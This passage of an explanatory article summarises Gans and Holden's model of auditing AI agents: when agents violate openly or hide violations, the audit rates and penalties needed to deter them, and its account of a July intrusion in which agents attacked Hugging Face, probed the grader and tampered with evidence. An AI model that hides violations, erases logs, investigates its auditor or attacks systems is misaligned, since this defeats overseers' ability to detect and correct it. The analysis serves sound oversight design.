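| 4% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 4% |
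| 10% | Follows the rules | Violates and hides it | 2% |
| 31% | Follows the rules | Follows the rules | No violation to catch |

When the chance of an audit rises from 4% to 10%, the first agent stops violating. For the second, an open violation is now worth 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 0, but a hidden one is still worth 100 − 40 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40. The second agent therefore hides its violation, and the chance of catching it falls from 4% to 2% even though the provider audits more often.

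The paper's central result is that more auditing deters some violations but leads the remaining violators to hide theirs more thoroughly, so the provider's rate of catching them can fall. The harm each one causes others can also rise. Nordqvist (2026) concludes in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that a falling detection rate among the remaining violators does not necessarily mean the problem has gone away.

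### When rare audits are enough

Audits can deter every type of agent if their probability is high enough. In the same notation, the provider needs

a ≥ (G − k) / (q·S)

for every type of agent and every level of concealment. In the example, the hardest case is the second agent's hidden violation, which requires 60 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 30%. With a penalty of 10,000, an audit rate of 3% would be enough. According to Gans and Holden, such rare audits work for every type under three conditions.

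Audits can deter a violation only if some evidence survives attempts to conceal it. If the second agent could erase all the evidence and this reduced its payoff by 40, q would be zero and the violation would still be worth 60 to it, whatever the audit rate or penalty. The provider would then have to make erasure harder, reduce what the agent gains from a violation, or remove some of the ways to hide one. A log the agent cannot tamper with helps because it keeps q above zero.

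The agent must also be unable to find out whether an audit is coming. Suppose the second agent could find out, but doing so reduced its payoff by 20. It could then violate only when no audit was coming, for an average payoff of 100 × (1 − a) − 20. The provider would need to audit at least 80% of the time to make this unattractive, and raising the penalty would not help. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates the auditor.

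Finally, the provider must be able to impose a penalty larger than the task's reward. If the second agent could lose at most 100, it would still gain 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 40 from a hidden violation, even if it were audited every time.

A related result concerns tasks that have no permitted solution. If the agent gets no reward for stopping, and the only penalty for an unauthorised attempt is losing the task's reward, then making the attempt is never worse for the agent than stopping, provided the attempt has no other drawback. Rewarding the agent for stopping would change this. Offering leniency to agents that disclose a violation may not help, because a fine low enough to encourage disclosure can be too low to deter the violation.

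Gans and Holden also consider a provider that picks its scoring method at random. Random scoring can give an honest agent and a cheating one the same average score even though their real work differs. Making the agent more averse to uncertain scores reduces the value of cheating, but the agent may do more to conceal any cheating that remains.

### The model and the July intrusion

Gans and Holden use the model to explain the attack on Hugging Face. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board. The grader gave credit only for a correct flag, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification. An agent that thought it had already been disqualified had nothing more to lose. The agents also expected the grader to use a method fixed in advance, which made the method worth investigating.

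On this account, the size of the penalty and the timing of the lottery did not meet the required conditions, and OpenAI controlled both. Gans and Holden think the evidence condition was met, because evidence of the main violation survived the tampering attempts that investigators observed. That judgement is reasonable for the attack as a whole, which left traces at two companies. It is less certain for individual agents, because Wijk and colleagues could not rule out false entries that left no sign.

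The explanation was also written after the event, so the model fits what happened but did not predict it. The incident can't show how the agents would have behaved under a different lottery or penalty. Nordqvist stresses that the paper reports no experiment and does not test its proposed controls in a company's network.

The results depend on several assumptions. The agent has to know the odds of an audit and choose the action that best serves its objective. A penalty written into training might not affect that choice, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its actions. Hiding a violation also has to set back the agent's objective. If the agent uses the provider's computing power to hide it, the setback may be close to zero. In the example, if there were no setback, the audit rate needed for the second agent would rise from 30% to 50%.

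The provider must also be honest, because it runs the lottery and judges the evidence. The model is therefore more useful to an operator that distrusts its agent than to a shop that distrusts its operator.

Still, Gans and Holden write that the same mechanisms apply to people, so the support firm could take the agent's place in the model, and a public authority could take the provider's. The authority would be in a weaker position because it can't raise penalties freely. The AI Act caps fines, and a firm can lose only what it owns. If the firm can easily rewrite the only log, the evidence does not survive, so more frequent inspections would do little to deter it. A hash stored outside the firm or the payment company's records would make concealment harder, which in the model helps more than a larger fine.

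More monitoring can also overwhelm the staff who must act on it. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to detect violations, and find that partial investment in the AI can congest enforcement instead of deterring violations. The problem is worst when staff must review every case the AI flags, and false alarms then matter as much as the ability to detect violations. If an authority used an AI to read logs and it raised false alarms as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and colleagues' test, the authority would spend much of its time investigating firms whose logs were accurate.
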